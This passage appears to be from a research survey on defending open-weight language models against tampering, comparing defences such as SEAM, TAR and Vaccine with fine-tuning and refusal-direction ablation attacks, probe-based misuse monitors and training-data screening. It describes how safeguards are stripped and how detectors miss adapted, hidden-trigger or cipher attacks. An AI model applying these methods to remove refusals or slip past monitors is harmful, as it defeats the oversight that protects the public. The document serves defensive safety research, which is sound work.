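$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sd}}(\theta) = \cos\big(g_a(\theta),\, g_b(\theta)\big),$$

where $g_a$ is the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and $g_b$ is the gradient of the loss on harmless ones. An attacker's training step of size $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta\,g_a$, which changes the harmless loss by about $-\eta\,(g_a \cdot g_b)$. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, that product is negative and the harmless loss goes up. Every step towards harmful answers then makes the model worse at everything else.

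SEAM is a kind of deliberate entanglement. In the worked example, the toxicity and formality directions overlapped, so neither attacker nor defender could change toxicity without also changing formality. SEAM is meant to cause harmful side effects only for the attacker, and it works through gradients over the weights rather than directions in the activations.

A short attack might not damage the model enough to deter an attacker, so SEAM adds a term that makes harmful answers harder to predict, which lengthens the attack. Another term trains refusals, which also helps preserve the model's abilities. Minimising the cosine exactly would require second derivatives for billions of weights, so SEAM estimates them by comparing gradients at slightly shifted weights. Wang and colleagues report that weak attacks left the protected models harmless and strong ones made them collapse.

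The derivation holds for small steps from the released weights. As training moves the weights further, both gradients change and may no longer be opposed.

### When the attacker keeps training

Qi and colleagues gave the first serious warning about such results in a 2024 paper on the durability of safeguards for open-weight models. They repeated the attacks on TAR and RepNoise with small changes, such as a different random seed, learning-rate schedule, prompt format or dataset, and these changes overturned the original conclusions.

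Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, left the attack as it was and simply ran it for longer. They first reviewed fifteen defences and found that their training losses fit four templates, although one defence, KT-IPA, combines two of them. Each template starts from an ordinary alignment loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$, which rewards refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones:

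| Template | Loss | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Stay safe under any small change $\delta$ | $\max_{\delta}\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta+\delta) + \lambda\mathcal{L}_c(\theta)$ | Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning |
| Remove harmful information | $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} - \beta\mathcal{L}_h + \alpha R_{\text{purge}}$ | RepNoise |
| Look ahead to attacked weights $\theta'$ | $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta')$ | TAR, Booster, CTRAP |
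| Tie harmful gains to other losses | $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{couple}}$ | SEAM, SDD |

In these formulas, $\mathcal{L}_c$ is the loss on ordinary tasks, $R_{\text{purge}}$ penalises structure in the activations for harmful text, and $R$ penalises whatever the developer wants to prevent after an attack. Zloczower and colleagues argue that every template prepares the model for a limited attacker, so there is no reason to expect the protection to last once an attacker's training moves the weights beyond the small change or short rehearsal that the template covers.

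They tested six of the defences on Llama-2-7B-chat, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr-7B. Vaccine trains refusals while disturbing the activations. VAA disturbs the weights and focuses on the safety examples the model currently handles worst. CTRAP trains the model to produce only an error token after a simulated harmful step, and SDD trains it to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text. The other two were Booster and SAM-unlearning, which looks for weights where small changes don't reverse the unlearning.

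The attack made three training passes over 9,000 harmful examples at each of three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs on defended models. A judge called StrongREJECT scored answers from 0 to 1 for how useful they would be to someone making the harmful request.

Harmfulness was higher at the end of the attack than at release in all 72 runs, by an average of 0.372. In most runs it rose during the first pass through the data, at about the same point as in the undefended model. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. The attack didn't always reduce capability. When Llama-2 was defended with Vaccine, its harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393, while its average accuracy on four standard tests rose from 45.1% to 53.7%.

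Scores counted as higher than at release even if they rose only slightly, and the smallest of the 72 increases was 0.022. The clear exception was VAA on Zephyr, whose harmfulness score never exceeded 0.069. But its accuracy was only 42.5% before the attack, compared with 66.4% for the undefended Zephyr, and fell to 37.8% after the attack at the highest learning rate.

In some other runs, the attack made the model more harmful but less capable. With CTRAP on Zephyr, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 and accuracy fell from 57.4% to 50.1%, far short of the collapse CTRAP aims for. VAA on Qwen3 came closer to collapse, with accuracy falling from 45.5% to 25.5%, not much better than guessing, as harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then dropped to 0.241.

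The experiment didn't include TAR, RepNoise or SEAM, and each run used a single random seed. It also doesn't rule out that a longer rehearsal would help. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tests this with a method called PATCHER, which simulates 300 steps of harmful fine-tuning, records the total change $\delta$ in the weights, and trains the model to refuse both with and without that change:

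$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta+\delta) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta).$$

Reusing each $\delta$ for 1,000 defence steps makes the long rehearsal computationally practical. The resulting defence can last longer than the attack simulated in training. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, after a real attack of 2,000 steps, the model complied with 18.2% of the harmful requests in the AdvBench benchmark, compared with 56.0% after plain safety training and 91.2% with TAR.

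However, the gain shrank when the attacker's harmful examples came from a different dataset, ToxicDPO. The rates were then 71.4% with PATCHER and 76.1% with plain safety training. Protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew. Rehearsing for much more than 300 steps brought little further benefit.

### Removing refusals without any training

All of these methods prepare for fine-tuning, but an attacker with the weights can delete the refusal direction instead. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, did this to versions of Llama-3.1-8B protected by SEAM and TAR. The attack success rates are for requests from a dataset called BeaverTails:

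| Model | Success without attack | Success after ablation | MMLU before ablation | MMLU after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 13% | 85% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| SEAM | 2% | 73% | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| TAR | 5% | 26% | 47.4% | 48.4% |

SEAM made little difference against ablation. Its trap works only if the attacker follows the harmful gradient. Ablation doesn't use a gradient, so the model kept nearly all its abilities.

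In the success rates after ablation, a request counts as a success if any of up to 96 variants of the edit worked, whereas the MMLU scores come from one variant. An attacker who had to choose one variant in advance would succeed less often. Kuo and colleagues found that a single variant, chosen using a separate set of requests, succeeded 58% of the time against SEAM and 6% against TAR.

TAR therefore looks much stronger. In an appendix, Kuo and colleagues suggest that this is because its simulated attacks suppress harmful behaviour more thoroughly than SEAM's losses do. They also plotted the three ablated models' activations after each model had written 128 tokens in reply to harmful and harmless requests. The activations for the two kinds of request were furthest apart in the TAR model, then in the SEAM model, then in the unprotected model. The models' resistance followed the same order.

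This doesn't explain TAR's result. After 128 tokens, a model that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones has written two very different kinds of text, so its activations should differ for that reason alone. The separation could be a result of refusing instead of its cause. The evidence is also limited to plots for three models, with no measure of distance. In a related plot of an unprotected model, several harmful requests had activations close to the harmless ones, and the model still refused them. And INSEP resisted ablation by bringing the two groups together, although it did so while the model was reading the request, before the model had written anything.

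Damage to the model is a simpler explanation for at least part of the gap. The TAR model scored about 20 points lower on MMLU than the unprotected model, and Che and colleagues had also found that their TAR model could hardly write fluent text. A model this damaged may often fail to give an answer that a judge would count as harmful.

The 26% may not be typical of TAR, either. In another experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, Kuo and colleagues used a different judge and a separate set of BeaverTails requests, and ablation succeeded 83% of the time against TAR and 99% against the unprotected model. For HarmBench, the paper reports two success rates, 33% and 77%, for what appears to be the same attack on TAR.

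As a remedy, Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which trains a model to resist ablation much as TAR trains it to resist fine-tuning. At regular intervals during training, ART computes the refusal direction at each layer and finds the layer where removing that direction most increases the likelihood of harmful answers. It then trains the model to keep harmful answers unlikely after that removal, and separately trains ordinary refusals.

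The improvement is 10 to 20 points, according to the paper's summary. On Gemma 3 1B, adding ART lowered the success rate of ablation alone from 80% to 64% with SEAM, from 76% to 55% with TAR, and from 93% to 49% with no other defence. In that last case, the model also refused 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

ART trains a model to resist ablation, but it doesn't help against fine-tuning. On Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the success rate of ablation from 99% to 65% but left that of fine-tuning at about 77%. With ART and TAR combined, fine-tuning succeeded 43% of the time and ablation 67%, so the two defences complement each other, but an attacker can still choose the more effective attack. Brugere and colleagues' automated search for the best edit also recovered much of the harm that ART had suppressed.

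### Does disturbing the representation last longer?

If Rosati and colleagues are right, methods that disturb the harmful representation should outlast methods that leave it alone. Their own comparison supports this, but Kuo and colleagues' fine-tuning attack on Llama-3.1-8B doesn't. It used 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful:

| Defence | What it trains for | Attack success after fine-tuning |
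|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.6% |
| RepNoise | Harmful activations that resemble noise | 75.8% |
| SEAM | Harmful and harmless gradients that oppose each other | 73.4% |
| Booster | Little gain from one harmful step | 71.8% |
| Vaccine | Refusals that survive disturbed activations | 56.8% |
| TAR | Safety after a simulated attack | 50.4% |

RepNoise, the only one of these defenses designed to erase the harmful representation, did worst. SEAM also did badly, perhaps because the harmless examples in the mixture repaired some of the damage its trap relies on.

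Circuit breaking, which turns harmful activations away from their original directions, did no better in Tamirisa and colleagues' tests. After fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 84.8% of the time against the circuit-broken model, compared with 72.5% against the safety-trained model it started from.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made the widest comparison in *TamperBench*, attacking 21 open-weight models in nine ways. For each model and attack, they tried 40 configurations and chose the one that produced the most harmful answers without lowering accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than a tenth. Every model, defended or not, reached a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 under at least one attack.

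One of the models was Llama-3-8B with CRL, an extension of circuit breaking. Under malicious attacks it averaged 0.85, the same as the undefended model. Under harmless fine-tuning it did somewhat better than the undefended model, averaging 0.26 compared with 0.35. Disturbing the representation may offer some protection against a customer who weakens a safeguard by accident, even if it doesn't stop someone who means to remove it.

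TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but its MMLU-Pro accuracy was about 18% before any attack, compared with 45% for both CRL and the undefended model. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. Since StrongREJECT scores useful answers higher, a less capable model should score lower even if it doesn't refuse more often. The limit on lost accuracy doesn't correct for this, because it is measured from each model's own accuracy before the attack.

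However, a defence that reduces a model's capability doesn't necessarily make it resistant to attack. Two of the seven defences that Hossain and colleagues trained themselves, CTRL and a variant of Vaccine that disturbs only selected layers, cut the accuracy of Llama models from 38–46% to 7–9%. Malicious attacks still brought these models' average harmfulness to at least 0.70.

Methods that disturb the representation at least do little damage to the model's general abilities. RepNoise lowered MMLU accuracy by only about a point in Rosati and colleagues' tests, and CRL caused almost no loss. But the evidence that these methods last longer is a single comparison, in which the attacker's examples came from the same dataset as the defender's. They probably did poorly elsewhere because scrambling the activations for one collection of harmful text leaves much of what the model needs in its weights,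 as Deeb and Roger found for unlearned facts.

The defences do better against weaker attacks. Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 fine-tuning steps on data that was only 2% harmful, and tuned Booster's settings against it. Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but reduced that of the base version of Llama-3-8B only to 0.41. Against the full-strength attack, neither Booster nor a version of TAR kept any of the models below 0.82.

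## How does the balance change with who holds the weights?

The provider of a hosted model can change its defences after every attack. Once the weights are public, attackers can study a fixed defence for as long as they like, and the developer can't alter their copies. How much a clean representation helps each side therefore depends on who can use it and who can respond last.

### Four kinds of access

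The most restricted users can only send text to a hosted model. The provider can steer the model, retrain it, delete parts of it and run a detector on its activations. A jailbreak works until the provider notices it and adjusts the defence, and then the attacker has to find another.

Some providers also sell fine-tuning. Customers choose the training examples and so influence the weights, but the provider runs the training and keeps the finished model on its own servers. The provider can test the model before customers use it, and can refuse to serve it.

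After an open release, anyone can steer the model, fine-tune it, or ablate or delete parts of it. *Deep Ignorance* quotes a warning from the 2025 International AI Safety Report that once people can download the weights, nobody can roll back all the copies. A developer can publish a safer version later, but attackers can keep the old one.

Someone who steals the weights has the same powers over their copy. Stolen weights might even have less protection than weights meant for release, because tamper-resistant training often makes a model less capable, and a developer that plans only to host its model has little reason to accept that loss. A thief might also get parts of the model that no developer would publish, such as the experts that Jin and colleagues' method removes before release. But far fewer people have stolen weights than released ones, and the developer's own service keeps its defences.

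| Situation | Who can steer, ablate, fine-tune or delete | Who moves last | What a clean representation adds for the defender | What it adds for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, prompts only | Only the provider | The provider | Easier detection, and steering with fewer side effects | Little, although jailbreaks can exploit the refusal direction |
| Hosted, with fine-tuning | The provider, but customers choose training data | The provider | The same, plus ways to monitor and steer the training | Possibly faster harmful training, which nobody has measured |
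| Open release | Anyone | The attacker | Help with training or deletion before release, and optional detection for companies that host a copy | Easier steering and ablation |
| Stolen weights | The thief on the stolen copy, the developer on its own | The thief, on the stolen copy | Nothing on the stolen copy beyond what the developer built into the weights | Easier steering and ablation |

In the last two rows, the attacker has the advantage unless the developer has removed dangerous knowledge from the weights or never put it there. The attacker then has to supply that knowledge. Nobody has found an equally lasting way to delete a propensity. When Orgad and colleagues removed the weights most responsible for harmful answers, fine-tuning restored much of the behaviour.

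### Detecting misuse in a hosted model

Better detection mostly helps the defender, and probes can provide it with little extra computation because they reuse activations the model has to compute anyway. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues reported in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025) that linear probes could match a separate classifier 2% of the size of the protected model, while adding almost no computation.

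Anthropic then built a larger system around a probe. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that monitors every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If the probe's score is high enough, a second classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, also examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

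In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. The system used about one-fortieth of the computing power of a single classifier that examined everything. An earlier two-stage system without a probe had a slightly lower refusal rate, 0.036%, so the main benefit of the probe was reduced computing. The probe also tended to make different mistakes from the second classifier, which is why combining them worked better than using either alone.

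Paid testers spent about 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts to break the system. They found one serious vulnerability and no jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. The single-classifier system had two serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, but these counts are too small to show which system is safer. Experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without a probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

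Google DeepMind has also put probes into use, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks on its Gemini models. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compared several designs on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows the errors of a simple linear probe, the probe they selected for further study, and Gemini 2.5 Flash itself when prompted to act as a classifier:

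| Type of input | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts wrongly flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long inputs missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
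| Attacks disguised as part of a story missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The simple probe averages its scores over the whole input, so one harmful request among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens hardly changes the average. The selected probe processes each activation with a small neural network and uses the highest-scoring short stretch of text. In long inputs, how a probe combines its scores can matter more than how cleanly the model represents the concept.

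The selected probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 8% of inputs where the probe's scores were most uncertain gave a lower overall error than using either alone, though that comparison had large uncertainty. Kramár and colleagues warn that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the detector.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes Reflection AI's detector, a recurrent network trained on the activations of the company's Beam model. The network updates a running memory at every token, so it takes account of earlier parts of a conversation. Its training data included more than a million labelled passages from sessions in which models used software tools. With a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, it caught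 93.1% of harmful passages and flagged 5.44% of harmless test sessions. With a threshold meant to flag at most 1%, it caught 65.0% of harmful passages.

The false-alarm rate was only 0.56% on a separate set of ordinary coding sessions, but if misuse is rare, most flagged sessions would still be harmless. Suppose one session in 10,000 is harmful and the detector catches 94% of those, as it did in the main test. Out of a million sessions, it would correctly flag 94 and wrongly flag about 5,600. Fewer than one flagged session in 50 would be harmful, so refusing them all would mostly block legitimate users. A provider could instead send the flagged sessions to a slower classifier, as Anthropic does.

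Running the detector on the same hardware as Beam reduced the number of tokens served by 4.8% with 64 simultaneous users, while running it on an extra processor reduced the number by 0.6%. When the researchers replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam, the detector cut the share of attempts that succeeded unflagged from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacker had developed those attacks without feedback from the detector, so someone who could test against it might do better.

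Because the detector scores every token, it can flag a harmful request and then stop flagging once the model refuses. That would suit selective steering, which Dang and Ngo applied only to flagged inputs.

These studies trained different detectors on existing models and didn't test whether detectors work better on models that represent misuse more cleanly. Sam and colleagues' experiments suggest that pretraining can make unsafe text easier for a probe to recognise, but how much this would help in a deployed system is unknown. The nonlinear detectors at Google DeepMind and Reflection AI can also use information that doesn't lie along a single direction, so cleaner representations may help them less.

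### Screening what customers train on

A provider that sells fine-tuning can examine the training examples before they affect the model. It could measure how far each example moves the activations along a known harmful direction. GradShield instead uses a direction in the space of the model's weights, so it doesn't need a clean activation direction.

In *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the score for a training example $x$ is

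$$\text{score}(x) = g(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta S(\theta_0),$$

where $g(x)$ is the gradient used to update the model on that example and $\theta_0$ stands for the weights before fine-tuning. $S$ measures how strongly the model prefers to begin its answer to a harmful request with a refusal. A training step of size $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta\,g(x)$, so it changes $S$ by about $-\eta$ times the score. Examples with high scores are the ones most likely to weaken refusal, even if their text looks harmless.

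The provider first fine-tunes the model on all the data and tests its safety. If the model passes, the provider doesn't need to calculate GradShield scores. If it fails, GradShield removes the examples with the highest scores and the provider trains again from the original weights. Calculating the scores takes about as long as one pass through the training data, which adds roughly 25% to the time of a four-pass fine-tuning job, and the second training run adds more.

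Hu and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 1,000 examples of summarising conversations and 100 harmful examples. When the harmful examples were explicitly harmful questions and answers, the attack success rate was 98% without a defence and 1% with GradShield. When they contained no openly harmful text but changed the model's identity, the rates were 75% and 1%. Llama Guard, which judges the content of each example, reduced the 98% rate to 7% but the 75% rate only to 53%. On a third dataset, which did less damage, GradShield lowered the rate from 16% to 6%, and two simpler defences did better.

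The method becomes less reliable when most of the data is harmful. When 90% of the examples were harmful, two rounds of filtering lowered the success rate from 97% to 25%, although the provider could still reject that job after the final safety test. A more serious problem is that Hu and colleagues assume the test will reveal any damage. They exclude attacks that use a hidden trigger or teach the model to answer in a cipher, because the model could still look safe on ordinary prompts.

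A model's recognition of harm tends to survive fine-tuning, so providers can also keep running a probe afterward, though they may have to retrain it. They can use preventative steering too, since they control the training run.

### A control channel that users can't write to

Ordinary models receive the developer's instructions and the user's text through the same stream of tokens, so users can write text that overrides the instructions. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, tried to prevent this by giving a model a separate input for control during pretraining. They explain the idea by writing an ordinary model's prediction as

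$$P(w \mid c) = \sum_k P(k \mid c)\,P(w \mid c, k),$$

where $w$ is the next token, $c$ is the text so far and $k$ is some property of the text, such as whether it comes from Wikipedia or Reddit. The factor $P(k \mid c)$ is the model's guess about that property. Anyone who writes part of the text can change the guess and so change what the model writes next. If the operator supplies $k$ directly, the model uses only $P(w \mid c, k)$ and no longer has to guess.

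The researchers built Mancelle-3B, a 3-billion-weight model with two parts. An encoder processes a list of properties that the upcoming text should or shouldn't have. A decoder writes the text and can read the encoder's output, but no connection lets the decoder change it. The researchers assembled the 844 available properties from the features of a sparse autoencoder.

During pretraining, the model received some of the properties of each stretch of text through a control channel before predicting that text. The researchers also spliced together pieces of different documents, which made the earlier text less useful for prediction and the channel more useful. The model therefore learned to depend on the channel, so an operator can later use it to steer the model.

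To test this, the researchers steered models towards various concepts and let attackers add text to the user's prompt to try to remove the concept from the answer. When another language model wrote the attacks, Mancelle-3B kept 92% of its score for expressing the concept. Two other small models that received their steering instructions in the prompt kept 26% and 19%, but a Pythia model specifically trained to follow such instructions kept 85%.

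Stronger attacks made the difference clearer. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning removed 2 of the 37 concepts successfully steered in Mancelle-3B, compared with 21 of 47 in the Pythia model. Another attack searched for input vectors that didn't correspond to any real words, which requires access to the model's internals. Under this attack, Mancelle-3B kept 81% of its score, while the Pythia model kept at most 42%. A stricter comparison used two models with about 400 million weights and the same training data and recipe. The one with the control channel again resisted much better.

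These results don't extend to attackers who can also change the model's internal state. The attack removed most of the steering when it optimised extra vectors that Mancelle-3B adds inside many of its layers. Adding an opposing direction to the activations weakened the control channel about as much as it weakened ordinary steering. Someone with the weights could also set the channel to a harmful property, if the list includes one. The design makes control reliable for whoever operates the model, which can be an attacker after an open release.

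Castillo and colleagues tested robustness to prompts and steering vectors but not to fine-tuning, and they used concepts from a general steering benchmark instead of refusals. A user of a hosted model might be able to influence the channel indirectly, because when no one is steering, the model predicts its own properties from the text it has seen. The researchers expect that to require access to the model's internals. Models with this design also scored slightly lower on general tests, which they attribute to repeating the training data nearly ten times.

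### What developers say when they release weights

Outsiders have little information about how developers filter their training data. *Deep Ignorance* found in 2025 that several major developers, including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, mentioned filtering harmful content out of pretraining data. None gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked that the filtering worked. Those details matter because a filter for abusive language protects against different harms than a filter for virology.

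Testing for tampering has no settled standard either. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025) identifies 16 technical challenges, from training data to monitoring after release, and argues that developers need to share their research methods and evaluations as well as their weights.

Attackers can gain the last move soon after a model's release. The Chinese company Moonshot AI, for example, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In between, the UK and US government institutes for AI security and standards tested the model's ability to help with cyberattacks (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). According to Callahan (*Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’*, 2026), the model's safeguards failed to stop it from assisting with offensive operations. If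 so, attackers wouldn't need to tamper with the safeguards to get that help.

While Moonshot was the only host, it could have added a detector for every user. Once the weights were public, each host had to decide whether to add one. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) announced software for running and further training the model on the day the weights came out. An attacker therefore doesn't have to wait for suitable tools, though using a model with 2.8 trillion weights takes a lot of hardware. By October, the research company Goodfire had described cyber-misuse monitors for Kimi K3, which Alfano and colleagues cite as related work. Companies that host the model can use such monitors, but people running their own copies can leave them out.

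### One developer, two kinds of data

A developer about to pretrain a model can decide separately whether to filter out toxic text and whether to filter out dangerous biology, because the two filters remove different documents.

For a hosted model, keeping some toxic text in the training data is reasonable. It made Li and colleagues' model less toxic after DPO or weak steering, and a provider can apply those defenses for every user. The provider should still test several proportions of toxic text, because those results come from a model with only a billion weights and the benefit shrank when the proportion rose too far.

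Biology is a closer decision. If the developer keeps dangerous documents in the pretraining data, researchers get better answers, and the developer can use a detector to look for misuse. But no detector catches everything, and anyone who stole the weights would get the knowledge too. *Deep Ignorance* suggests a compromise in which the developer filters the pretraining data and gives trusted users access to a separate database of sensitive documents. This should work technically, because the paper's filtered models could answer questions about documents in the prompt. Filtering seems the better choice, even for a hosted model, if the developer can check who its users are and protect the database.

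For an open release, the decision about toxic text depends on which versions people use. Developers often publish the pretrained model alongside the one with safety training. On Toxigen, Li and colleagues' pretrained models scored 49.50 with 10% toxic data and 41.40 without it, while the DPO-trained versions scored 27.45 and 38.86. The toxic data therefore made the first version worse and the second better. If a share $q$ of all use involves the DPO-trained version and the rest involves the pretrained one, toxic data lowers average toxicity when

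$$27.45q + 49.50(1-q) < 38.86q + 41.40(1-q),$$

which means that $q$ must be above about 0.42. With the scores on Real Toxicity Prompts, it must be above about 0.47. A developer that publishes only the safety-trained version could therefore keep some toxic text, but one whose users mostly want the pretrained version should filter it.

This calculation covers ordinary use and gives deliberate abuse no more weight than an accidental insult. It leaves out steering because users can switch it off. Determined attackers probably matter less to this choice, because in the few experiments so far, pretraining data made little consistent difference to how well models resisted harmful fine-tuning.

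For an open release, the decision about dangerous biology is much easier. The developer should filter it out of the training data, because neither a detector nor a restricted database can protect a downloaded copy. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering also withstood far more fine-tuning than the alternatives. Adding circuit breaking would make it harder to get help with a dangerous paper supplied in the prompt, at least until someone fine-tuned the model. Before publishing the weights, the developer should test the model against long fine-tuning runs on relevant documents, and against fine-tuning combined with supplied papers, which defeated every defence in the study.

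The developer has to decide before pretraining whether to filter the biology out of the training data, which may be long before it decides whether to publish the weights. If an open release is at all likely, the developer should filter, because removing the biology afterwards would mean relying on unlearning or training a new model.
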